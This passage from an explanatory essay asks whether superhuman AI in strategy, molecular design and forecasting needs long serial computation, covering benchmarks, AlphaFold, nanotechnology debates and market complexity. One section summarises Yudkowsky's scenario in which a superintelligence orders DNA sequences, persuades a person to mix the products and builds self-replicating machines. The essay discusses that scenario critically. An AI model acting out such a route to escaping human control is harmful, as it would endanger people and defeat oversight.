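Vending-Bench, a 2025 test from the company Andon Labs, is closer to ordinary business. A model runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each decision is easy, but the model has to keep making sensible ones for months of simulated time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs and ended with more money on average than the one person who tried the test. But every model failed badly in some runs, for example by misreading a delivery date, assuming it had been cheated and never recovering.

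Andon Labs found no clear link between these failures and the point where the model's context window filled up, so running out of memory doesn't seem to explain them. A lack of serial steps is an even less likely explanation, because checking a delivery date takes very few. The failures resemble the mistakes that accumulate in long chains, except that here one misunderstanding could ruin a whole run.

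In a harder version of the test, where suppliers may overcharge or fail to deliver, Claude Opus 4.6 ended a simulated year with about $8,000 on average, according to results from February 2026. Andon Labs roughly estimated that a good strategy could earn $63,000. The model negotiated and compared prices but seems to have missed much of the available profit.

Diplomacy, a board game set in Europe before the First World War, tests how well players negotiate alliances. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games against people and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. Cicero combined a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, which wrote the messages, with a separate planning program that predicted the other players' moves and chose its own. The result may therefore not show that a language model can plan, but it does show that a system can negotiate well when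 its language model does little or none of the planning.

### Strategy outside games

Business, politics and war have no fixed rules that would let a strategist search through every possible move. Competitors adapt to the strategist's actions, goals are often vague, and results can take years to appear. More computation helps with some parts of the job, such as scheduling supplies, comparing thousands of scenarios or reading every relevant document. Much of this computation can run in parallel, and programs can do most of the rest.

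Looking further ahead helps less when predictions are poor, because errors compound. If a planner predicts each response to its actions correctly 80% of the time, a plan that depends on ten correct predictions works out as expected only about 11% of the time. Calculating the later steps more exactly can't improve those odds. The planner would do better to prepare for several outcomes, act, and revise the plan once it sees what happened.

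Vague goals also limit what search can do. When a planner scores many options, the one with the highest score is often overrated. If all the options are equally good and the scoring errors follow a bell curve, the top-scoring option of ten is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations of the error on average, and the top-scoring option of 1,000 by about 3.2. The larger search finds nothing better but leaves the planner more confident in its choice. Stockfish's estimates of chess positions are reliable enough to keep this problem small, but strategists have no similarly reliable way to score their plans.

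Experience with long-range strategies is also scarce, as Lunt pointed out. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself in 40 days, but a person who follows one five-year strategy after another will see eight results in a 40-year career. A language model starts with what people have written about thousands of past strategies, and many copies can gather experience at the same time. But the results still take years to arrive, and past records rarely show what would have happened under a different strategy.

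Human strategists work under the same limits, so the limits alone don't prevent a model from becoming superhuman. People also plan with far fewer sequential steps than a language model can use, and no known experiment shows that planning better than people do requires chains of reasoning too long for a model and its programs. How well a model plans probably depends more on its judgement, its information and its ability to keep a long project on course than on these limits.

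A model could still gain a large advantage by training on millions of simulated attempts in fields where a simulator captures most of what matters, such as logistics or some kinds of military planning. How well its plans worked outside the simulator would depend on how accurately the simulator represented the opponents.

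## Protein folding, molecular design and nanotechnology

A molecular designer has one advantage over a strategist, because physicists already know the rules that atoms follow. In principle, quantum mechanics predicts how any group of atoms will behave, but the calculation is difficult. Proteins are the best test of whether it needs a long chain of steps. A neural network with a fixed number of layers has predicted their shapes in minutes, a task that for decades seemed to take more computation than anyone could supply.

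### Levinthal's count

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, and most proteins work only after the chain folds into a particular shape. In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain has far too many possible shapes to try them all. In a common version of his argument, each of 100 residues can take three positions, which gives 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, shapes. Trying 10 trillion shapes a second would take more than 10^27 years, yet proteins fold in seconds or even milliseconds.

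Levinthal's own answer, as *Protein Structure Prediction* explains, was that neighbouring residues quickly form stable local structures, which leave far fewer possibilities for the rest of the chain. If every residue could find its place independently, 100 residues with three positions each would need at most 300 tries. Real residues affect each other, but according to *The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences*, even a small energy penalty for bad local arrangements brings the estimated folding time down to a realistic level.

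*Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times* (Ivankov and Finkelstein, 2020) reviews the physics behind this. In the theory that Finkelstein helped develop, folding time still grows exponentially with the number of residues *n*, but the exponent is roughly *n*^(2/3) instead of *n*. For 100 residues that is about e^22, compared with about e^110 for 3^100.

In 1998, two groups of computer scientists gave another reason for pessimism when they proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard even in a simplified model. In this model, each residue either repels water or doesn't, the chain lies on a grid, and the best fold has the most contacts between water-repelling residues. NP-hard means that a fast general method for this problem would also give a fast way to solve every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. Few researchers expect such a method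 to exist. But the obstacle here is the total amount of work, because a computer with enough processors could score all the folds at once.

*The Role of Chemistry* argues that real folding is probably easier than this model, because a chain moves toward lower energy and visits only a tiny share of the shapes it could take. The proofs also cover every possible sequence, including many that would never settle into one shape. Evolution has mostly kept sequences that fold, since a protein that takes longer than a cell's lifetime to fold is of little use to the cell.

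### Simulating a protein step by step

The direct way to predict folding is molecular dynamics. A program calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. Atoms vibrate so fast that each step can cover only about 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). A simulation of one millisecond therefore takes about 5 × 10^11 steps. More processors can share the work within a step, but the steps must run in order because each one starts from the atom positions calculated in the last.

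This is the best real example of the long serial computations that the premise describes. A language model that wrote 100 tokens a second would take about 160 years to simulate a millisecond, even if each step needed only one token. Each step would need far more, because it updates the positions of thousands of atoms.

Specialised machines do much better. D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, builds a series of supercomputers called Anton almost solely for molecular dynamics. Around 2010, the original Anton ran the first protein simulation to cover a millisecond. The laboratory announced Anton 3 in 2021 and says it can simulate more than 100 microseconds a day for a system of a million atoms, so a millisecond takes about ten days. At 2 femtoseconds per step, the machine completes each step in less than 2 microseconds.

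*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* gives a theoretical reason to expect that no general shortcut exists. In 1982, Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed that billiard balls bouncing off each other and walls can carry out any computation. A method that always predicted the balls' final positions without following the collisions would therefore also be a shortcut for every computation. This result assumes finite precision, and the problem is even harder with unlimited precision.

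A billiard-ball computer works only if every ball moves exactly as planned. In a cell, water molecules constantly jostle a protein, and a tiny difference in its starting position soon leads to a very different path. Chemists therefore seldom need one exact path. They usually want averages, such as the fraction of time a protein is open, which they can often estimate by combining many shorter simulations. In 2020 and 2021, volunteers' computers in the Folding@home project simulated a total of 0.1 seconds (100 milliseconds) of coronavirus protein motion by running many short simulations in parallel.

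### How AlphaFold 2 avoids the simulation

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. It relies heavily on attention, as transformers do, but it isn't a language model.

Before the network runs, other software searches databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines up their sequences. If two residues touch, a mutation in one often comes with a compensating mutation in the other. Residues that change together across many species are therefore probably close together in the folded protein.

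The network stores this information in two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one for every pair of residues. It passes both through 48 blocks in sequence, and each block uses each table to update the other. The blocks also make the distances between residues consistent. For example, if residue A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. A second part of the network then turns the tables into atomic coordinates in eight rounds. Each of the 48 blocks has its own weights, but the eight rounds share one set, according to *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine*.

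The program then feeds its output back into the network and repeats the process, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. Four passes take the protein through 4 × 48 = 192 of the large blocks. Even if each block contained 500 serial steps, the total would be under 100,000. Simulating a millisecond of molecular dynamics takes about five million times as many time steps.

The number of blocks still matters. To see how a prediction develops, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate output stage for every block. For a bacterial protein called LmrP, the network found the final structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a coronavirus protein with only 106 residues, it rearranged the structure several times and needed nearly all the blocks.

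AlphaFold 2 was tested in CASP14, a 2020 competition in which groups predicted protein structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 for the next best method. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports a summed competition score of 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the runner-up. Not counting the database search, a later version of AlphaFold 2 takes about a minute on one graphics processor for a protein of 384 residues, and about two hours for one of 2,500.

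### Why a shortcut existed

Many proteins fold into the same stable shape whatever position they start from, so a program can predict that shape without simulating the folding. Similarly, someone can predict that a marble will come to rest at the bottom of a bowl without tracing its path. But predicting where the marble will be after exactly half a second may well require a simulation.

The network also had data on the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, each of which had often taken laboratories months or years to work out. One of the sequence databases covers more than 2 billion proteins. Jumper and colleagues added some 350,000 of the network's own high-confidence predictions to the training data. Training took about 11 days. So AlphaFold 2 depends on a search that evolution had already carried out and on measurements that biologists had made.

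A plain transformer can also learn some of this. In 2022, researchers at Meta trained one with up to 15 billion parameters to fill in missing residues in protein sequences, then used it to build ESMFold, which predicts a protein's structure from a single sequence. The transformer's learned parameters partly replaced the database search that AlphaFold 2 uses. ESMFold was faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurate on average.

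### Where the shortcut weakens

AlphaFold 2 becomes much less accurate when its database search finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and more than about 100 add little. Jumper and colleagues tested this by leaving out two of the largest databases. Average accuracy fell by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale. Accuracy hardly changed for most proteins but fell by more than 20 points for a few. The researchers suspect that the network needs the sequences to find the rough shape and can refine it without them.

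Protein motion is harder to predict. Many proteins work by switching between shapes, but AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the structure most likely to appear in the database, usually a single static one. In 2025, Microsoft researchers addressed this with BioEmu, a network that generates a range of shapes for each protein. They trained it partly on more than 200 milliseconds of simulated molecular dynamics, or about 10^14 time steps of 2 femtoseconds each. BioEmu's shortcut therefore relied on serial computation that other machines had already done.

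New chemistry is harder still. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to small molecules such as drugs. In 2025, Matthew Masters and colleagues tested it and similar programs by altering a protein's binding pocket so that the usual molecule should no longer fit or stick. The programs often put the molecule there anyway. They had apparently learned where such molecules usually bind, but not enough physics to predict that the alterations would prevent binding.

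### Designing proteins

Protein design reverses the problem. The designer starts with a desired shape or function and looks for a sequence that produces it. This can be easier than prediction because the designer may choose any sequence that works, including an unusually stable one, whereas someone studying a natural protein has to take the sequence as it is. The engineer K. Eric Drexler made this point in 1981.

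A typical method today uses one network to generate backbones, a second to propose sequences for them and a third to predict whether those sequences will fold as intended. Laboratories then make the most promising proteins. David Baker of the University of Washington, who led much of this work, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind. A team led by Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR gene editing, has since designed a new enzyme that binds and cuts DNA, as Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* reports.

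In 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported that about 16% of the antibodies its Chai-2 model designed bound to their targets. It tested up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets and found at least one that bound for half of the targets. If every design had an independent 16% chance of binding, at least one of 20 designs would bind for 97% of targets. So failures cluster on particular targets, and generating more designs may not help much with those.

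### Drexler's nanotechnology

"Nanotechnology" now covers many ordinary products, including fine powders, coatings and chips with very small parts. Drexler meant machines that would build objects almost atom by atom by guiding reactive molecules to exact positions, a far more ambitious idea that he proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992). The machines he described could make stiff, diamond-like parts, and some could copy themselves.

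Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in 2001 that this was impossible. He wrote that controlling a reaction would mean controlling all the atoms around it, and that there isn't enough room for that many manipulating "fingers". The fingers would also stick to the atoms they moved. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. He pointed to the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, as proof that a molecular machine can guide reactions. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to build. Drexler said his machines would do their chemistry without water or enzymes.

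They disagreed about chemistry, and no amount of computation in a language model would have changed who was right. A panel of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such machines could carry out, or how fast and accurately, and it recommended experiments.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, included nanotechnology in a well-known scenario. In a 2008 version, a superintelligence works out how to design proteins for chosen functions, emails the DNA sequences to companies that make them, and persuades someone to mix the products. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine that builds better ones. In a 2022 version, the final products are "diamondoid bacteria" that multiply using sunlight and air. The scenario assumes that the AI gets the design right with few or no experiments of its own.

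In 2023 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, reviewed research on such diamond-like machines and found a small, mostly theoretical literature. The main experimental project, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, had moved atoms on silicon but had not managed to build with diamond. titotal concluded that the field had largely stalled and that even a very capable AI would need a long programme of experiments.

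Some readers replied that the scenario doesn't depend on diamond. Bacteria already show that molecular machines can copy themselves, and a superintelligence might find a material nobody has considered. This is a reasonable argument against treating failed diamond experiments as decisive. But nobody can check the chemistry of an unspecified material, so the forecast becomes harder to test.

People have also argued online about whether thought can replace experiments. One participant imagined 10,000 of the best scientists, with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but only 10^30 operations of computing power and almost no experiments. He gave them roughly a 40% chance of designing working nanotechnology. An entrepreneur who is trying to build Drexler's machines was sure they would fail, and compared their task to guessing how many fingers he was holding up behind his back.

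The comparison goes too far, because physical laws constrain molecules and nothing similar constrains the fingers. But the entrepreneur also made the more specific objection that some reaction sequences for building with diamond had looked good in simulations that were practical to run, then failed in the laboratory. The scientists in the thought experiment could avoid such failures only by using more exact calculations, which take an enormous amount of computation.

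### The cost of quantum chemistry

How strongly atoms bond depends on their electrons, and each electron repels all the others. For small molecules, chemists often use a very accurate method called CCSD(T), whose computing time grows with the seventh power of the number of atoms. Doubling the number of atoms makes the calculation take 2^7 = 128 times as long. With density functional theory, a faster and more common method, the time grows roughly with the third power, so doubling the atoms makes it take eight times as long. The table is based on the assumption that 20 atoms take one processor an hour with either method.

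| Atoms | Cost grows as *N*^3 | Cost grows as *N*^7 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 40 | 8 hours | 5 days |
| 80 | 2.7 days | 1.9 years |
| 160 | 21 days | 239 years |

Almost all of this growth is in total work. The part of CCSD(T) that takes the most computation is a correction for groups of three electrons interacting at once. This correction is a huge sum whose terms can be calculated on separate processors. If the work divides evenly, 128 processors finish the 40-atom calculation in about an hour, the time one processor needs for 20 atoms. A million processors would reduce the 239 years to about two hours. But they would need about 2,400 years for 1,600 atoms, so chemists need a better approximation at that size.

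Approximations have already greatly reduced the computation required. Electrons that are far apart hardly affect each other, and in 2013 Frank Neese's group used this to run a version of CCSD(T) on crambin, a small protein with 644 atoms. Density functional theory needs less computation, but its standard forms largely miss van der Waals forces, the weak attraction between nearby surfaces. A molecular machine with sliding parts would depend heavily on these forces. Chemists can add corrections for them, but they need data to check the corrections.

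Networks can also learn to predict the results of long calculations. In 2025, Meta and its partners released more than 100 million density functional calculations, which had taken about 6 billion processor-hours, for training networks that predict the forces on atoms. These networks can run molecular dynamics much faster than density functional calculations can, but they also reproduce the errors of that method. Their predictions are least certain for structures unlike any in the training data, which would include most of Drexler's machines.

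### What limits each step

Someone who wants to build a new molecular machine has to design it, predict how it would behave, find a way to make it, and test it.

| Step | Main limits |
|---|---|
| Design | Search through possible structures |
| Simulation | Total work for accurate forces, depth for long motions |
| Synthesis route | Search, and missing data on which reactions work |
| Experiment | Missing data, and time in the laboratory |

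Design is mostly parallel, since a computer can generate and score many candidates at once. This approach works well for proteins because the scoring networks are fairly reliable. There is no collection of working diamond-like machines comparable to the one for proteins, so a search for such machines could easily favour candidates that score well only because of errors in the scoring.

Depth matters most in simulation. A designer who needs to know how a moving part behaves over a millisecond may have to simulate about 5 × 10^11 time steps. A language model can use a tool call to run them in a simulator, so it doesn't have to compute them itself.

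For ordinary molecules, planning a synthesis means working backwards from the product to chemicals that suppliers sell. Small losses compound, so thirty reactions that each convert 90% of the material leave only 4% at the end. Drexler's machines present a further problem, because the tools for building them would themselves have to be molecular machines. Existing tools are far too slow. In 1989, IBM researchers took about 22 hours to spell the company's name by moving 35 xenon atoms with a scanning microscope. At that pace, moving a million atoms would take about 70 years.

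Experiments also form a serial chain when each result determines the next test. If a project needs 100 rounds of two weeks each, it takes almost four years even if the computation between rounds is instant. Better reasoning can reduce the number of rounds by making each experiment more informative, and a larger laboratory can run more tests in each round. The main uncertainty in Yudkowsky's scenario is how far a superintelligence could reduce the number of rounds, which depends little on how many layers a transformer has.

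### Language models with simulators and laboratories

Language models already coordinate parts of this work. In 2025, Kyle Swanson and colleagues at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub described a "virtual lab" in which several copies of GPT-4o discussed and decided how to design nanobodies, small relatives of antibodies, against new coronavirus variants. The models chose and combined existing specialised programs, including a version of AlphaFold, and these programs did nearly all the molecular calculation. People made 92 of the designs, and two bound better to recent variants.

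In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model proposed mixtures for making proteins outside living cells, and robots tested them and sent back the results. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the companies reported a 40% reduction in cost. This was a wide search guided by feedback, with thousands of tests in each round but only six rounds. Robots can repeat one kind of test thousands of times much more easily than they can do the varied, fiddly work of an ordinary research project. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, said robotics isn't close to doing that work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

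### Anthropic's enzyme claim

Anthropic made the claim behind that controversy on 23 September 2026, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The company said its Claude model had found a previously unknown enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

The researchers asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents (copies of the model that plan and act on their own) worked for 21 hours. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that they examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes, narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20, and processed about 210 million tokens. One agent spotted a series of evenly spaced repeats "by eye", as *Claude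 found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) puts it. The agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

Those 210 million tokens come to about 220,000 per agent. One model writing all of them at 100 tokens a second would need 24 days. The search therefore did a lot of work in parallel, and little of it had to be done in sequence. It also relied on DNA sequences that biologists had already collected, so it is evidence about finding patterns in data but provides little evidence about designing molecules.

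Biologists had already identified the enzyme in a large virus that infects bacteria. The apparent discovery was the arrangement around it, a long array of repeats and a second gene whose role is unknown. Anthropic named the system ART. In the laboratory, its scientists found that the array produces a series of distinct short RNAs, as CRISPR arrays do. That fits a programmable system, but they have not shown that ART edits genes or worked out what it does. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that people carried out all the experiments and that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. The results are in a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

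A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. He said he had shared dissertation drafts and analyses with Claude through a private account. According to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he also said his team had been sharing its research with the model.

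Mestre told CNN, in a report published by Scripps News, that his material might have reached the model through training, but he doesn't claim to know that Anthropic took his work. He thought it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists had contributed more knowledge and direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. A biologist at the University of Texas at Austin made a similar point and noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

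If Claude had been exposed to Mestre's work, it may have recognised a pattern already described there. If not, it picked out something unusual among thousands of candidates, a task that Anthropic says would take an expert weeks or months. Outsiders can't tell which happened without access to the training data and the agents' records. Either way, finding out what ART does will take slow laboratory work.

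## Predicting markets, economies and politics

Nobody has written down the rules that traders, voters and governments follow, as physicists have for molecules. Traders, voters and governments also react to one another, so a program that simulates a stock market has to run in rounds. In each round, every simulated trader looks at the latest price and decides whether to buy or sell, and their orders set the price for the next round. With one round per second, a year of trading takes almost 6 million rounds, and each can start only after the previous one ends. This is the main reason to think that social prediction needs many serial steps.

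A language model can use a program to compute such rounds, but only if someone can specify how real traders react. The premise would be stronger if prediction took too much computation even for a forecaster who knew everyone's aims, and several theorems seem to suggest that it does.

### Finding an equilibrium

Economists often predict behaviour by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. For example, a footballer who always shoots penalties to the left is easy to stop, so in equilibrium the kicker and the goalkeeper both choose sides at random, with particular probabilities. In 1950 John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, but his proof doesn't give a fast way to find one.

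Finding one is like a treasure hunt in which each place has at most one clue leading onward and at most one clue leading to it. The hunt starts at a place that no clue leads to. The path can't loop back, so it must end somewhere. But the number of places grows exponentially with the size of the game, and the number of clues to follow may too. Posting a person at every place, which made the earlier treasure hunt much faster, would take exponentially many people. PPAD is the class of problems that a computer can turn into hunts of this kind.

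Tim Roughgarden's lectures, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), trace the proof that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved this in 2006 for games with four players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the proof to two. The proofs build games whose equilibria reproduce a circuit's computation gate by gate. A decade later, Aviad Rubinstein showed that even finding an approximate equilibrium is probably hard. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than some small fixed amount by switching, and finding one probably takes about *n*^(log *n*) steps for a game with *n* options per player, or around 10^30 steps for 1,000 options.

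*Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) showed that it is at least as hard to find the prices that balance supply and demand for every good in the standard Arrow–Debreu model of an economy as to find a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game. It also showed that slightly randomising a game's payoffs doesn't make its equilibria easy to find, so the hard games aren't just rare exceptions.

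All these results assume that PPAD contains problems no computer can solve in polynomial time, which nobody has proved. They also cover games in general, and some kinds of game are much easier to solve. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in a penalty kick, a computer can find an equilibrium in polynomial time.

The bigger problem for the sceptic is that a forecaster doesn't have to find an equilibrium, because real traders have no better way to find one. As the computer scientist Kamal Jain put it, if your laptop can't find it, neither can the market. Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that anyone who thinks Nash's theorem matters for debates about free markets should think the hardness result matters too. That seems right, but the result gives us much more reason to doubt that equilibrium describes what people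 do than to think people are hard to predict.

In 1997 Richard Thaler ran a contest in the Financial Times in which readers chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the winner was whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. Perfectly rational players who expected the same of each other would all have chosen 0 or 1, but the winning number was 13. Starting from an average of 50 and repeatedly taking two-thirds gives 33, 22, 15 and 10, so predicting the winning number took three or four steps of arithmetic and some idea of how far ahead other readers would think.

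### Market efficiency and P = NP

In *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (2010), the finance researcher Philip Maymin connects market prediction to the open question of whether P equals NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. He considers weak efficiency, which means that current prices already reflect everything traders could learn from past prices. Checking whether a trading rule would have made money is quick, but the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the amount of price history they use. Maymin argues that traders who could always find the profitable rules quickly could solve every NP problem quickly. Since most computer scientists think P and NP differ, he concludes that markets are probably inefficient.

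The theorem relies on an unusually strict definition of efficiency. Many economists call a market efficient if nobody can profit from its pricing errors after costs. By that definition, the difficulty of finding patterns would help keep markets efficient, because nobody can profit from a pattern that nobody can find. The theorem is also a worst-case result, whereas a trader needs only a few patterns that happen to be easy to find.

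*Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) builds on Maymin's theorem by arguing that competition, which pushes prices down to the cost of making one more unit, requires P and NP to differ. If so, no market can be both efficient and competitive. The argument depends on a further assumption about markets and on Maymin's definition of efficiency.

P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, although *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation about unpublished results. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a related conjecture about algebraic formulas, but this doesn't settle P versus NP (Root.cz, *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't help a trader predict next week's prices.

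Jasmina Hasanhodzic, Andrew Lo and Emanuele Viola proposed a more practical definition in *A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (2009). They call a market efficient with respect to a given amount of a resource, such as memory, if no strategy limited to that amount can make a profit. Suppose a price goes up, up and down, over and over. A trader who remembers only the last move knows that a rise follows every fall but has to guess after a rise, so is right two-thirds of the time. Remembering the last two moves is enough to predict the next one every time.

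In the model, traders also move the price. Those with little memory can create bubbles and other patterns, and traders with more memory can profit from them. An advantage therefore depends on what the other traders can do, and it may not take much memory, since the trader who remembers two moves needs a table with only three entries.

### Errors that double

Small starting errors grow quickly in a chaotic system, as they do in simulations of a jostled protein. If the error in a forecast doubles every *D* days, the forecast stays useful for about

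*D* × log2(largest acceptable error / starting error)

days. With daily doubling and a starting error one-thousandth of the acceptable one, that is ten days. Ten more days means ten more doublings, so the starting measurements have to be 2^10 = 1,024 times finer.

The computation grows much more slowly. With the same time step, a 20-day simulation takes twice as many steps as a ten-day one, and each number needs only ten more binary digits. A forecaster will therefore usually run out of precise measurements long before running out of serial steps. Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

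Nobody has measured a reliable doubling time for errors in economic forecasts, and some quantities stay predictable for longer than others. A meteorologist can't say whether it will rain in London on 3 July next year but can safely say that July will be warmer than January. Similarly, it is much easier to predict how many people in a large country will retire next year than which company will fail first.

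A forecaster may also lack information, such as the fact that two ministers have privately agreed to resign. Many important events also have few precedents. The United States, for example, has had only about a dozen recessions since the Second World War, under very different conditions.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that market prices cannot reflect all available information if gathering it costs money. Suppose researching a company properly costs $1 million. If the share price immediately reflected the findings, whoever paid for the research would earn nothing from it. People would then stop paying for research, and the price could no longer reflect what it would have uncovered. Prices therefore have to stay wrong by enough to make research worthwhile. A superhuman trader could profit from these errors, particularly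 if it did research more cheaply than its rivals, but every trade on its findings would move the price and reduce the remaining profit.

In Brian Arthur's El Farol problem (1994), named after a bar in Santa Fe, 100 people decide independently each week whether to go to the bar, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. If everyone trusts a forecast below 60, all 100 go, and if everyone trusts a forecast of 60 or more, nobody goes. No single forecast is therefore right once everyone believes it, however long the forecaster computes. In Arthur's simulations, people used a variety of simple rules and switched to whichever had worked best lately, and attendance fluctuated around 60.

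In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecaster can often allow for the public's reaction and still publish a correct forecast. If some people stay away when the forecast attendance is 30 and others only when it is 70, actual attendance falls gradually as the forecast rises, and at some point it equals the forecast. A private forecast doesn't change the outcome until someone acts on it.

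### Ten thousand weak predictions

"Superhuman" forecasting of events should mean giving more accurate probabilities than the best human forecasters working as a team on the same questions with similar access to information. In markets, "superhuman" should mean earning more than the best human traders after costs, for the same risk. Neither standard should require being right all the time, because much of the future is unpredictable for everyone.

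A trader can reach that standard with predictions that are barely better than chance. Fund managers measure skill with the information ratio, which is the average yearly return above a benchmark divided by how much that extra return varies (its standard deviation). Richard Grinold's "fundamental law of active management" (1989) says that

information ratio ≈ correlation × √(number of independent bets per year),

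where the correlation is between the predictions and what happens. With a correlation of 0.02 and 10,000 bets, the ratio is 0.02 × 100 = 2, which is excellent.

For even-money bets, a correlation of 0.02 means being right 51% of the time. At that rate, a trader who makes 10,000 bets of $1 a year wins about 5,100 and loses 4,900, for a gain of $200 with a standard deviation of $100. The trader would lose money in about one year in 44. Someone who makes four bets a year would have to be right every time to reach the same ratio of expected gain to standard deviation.

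The 10,000 bets come to 40 per trading day, and a model could make each prediction in a single forward pass, with all 40 in parallel. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023), Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang tested something similar by asking ChatGPT whether news headlines published after its training data ended were good or bad for a company's shares. The answers helped to predict the next day's returns, especially for small companies. In later versions of the paper, Lopez-Lira and Tang found that the profits shrank as more people used language models, which is consistent with Grossman and Stiglitz's argument.

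Grinold's formula assumes that the bets are independent, and real bets rarely are. A trader who buys 40 different shares because interest rates seem likely to fall has made something closer to one bet. If the results of every pair of bets have a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation in the example rises from $100 to about $1,005, and the ratio drops from 2 to 0.2. The average gain is 2 cents per dollar bet, so a trading cost of 1 cent per dollar halves the ratio. The calculation shows that a market edge doesn't require deep computation, but finding 10,000 nearly independent bets with any edge at all is hard.

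### ForecastBench

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Danny Halawi and colleagues built one of the first serious forecasting systems that used language models. It searched for news articles, used versions of GPT-4 to reason about them, and averaged several forecasts. On 914 questions from forecasting platforms, its average Brier score was 0.179, while the human crowd scored 0.149. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

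By July 2026 the best systems had likely caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench's questions are about events that haven't happened yet. Half come from prediction platforms and half from data series such as share prices. A system from the company Cassi AI was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (one-sided *p* = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (*p* between 0.14 and 0.16). These results don't establish that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters.

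The human data in this comparison are limited. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that they come from 39 superforecasters who made one set of forecasts in July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions and 521 of their data questions have resolved, and the AI systems answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that its own comparison gets less reliable with time.

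On the market questions, forecasters see a recent market price, so they can do well just by copying it. Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, calculated the score a forecaster would get by doing this on the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect.

| Forecast on market questions | Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's basic models, price hidden | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's basic models, price shown | 68.1 |
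| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best entry | 76.6 |

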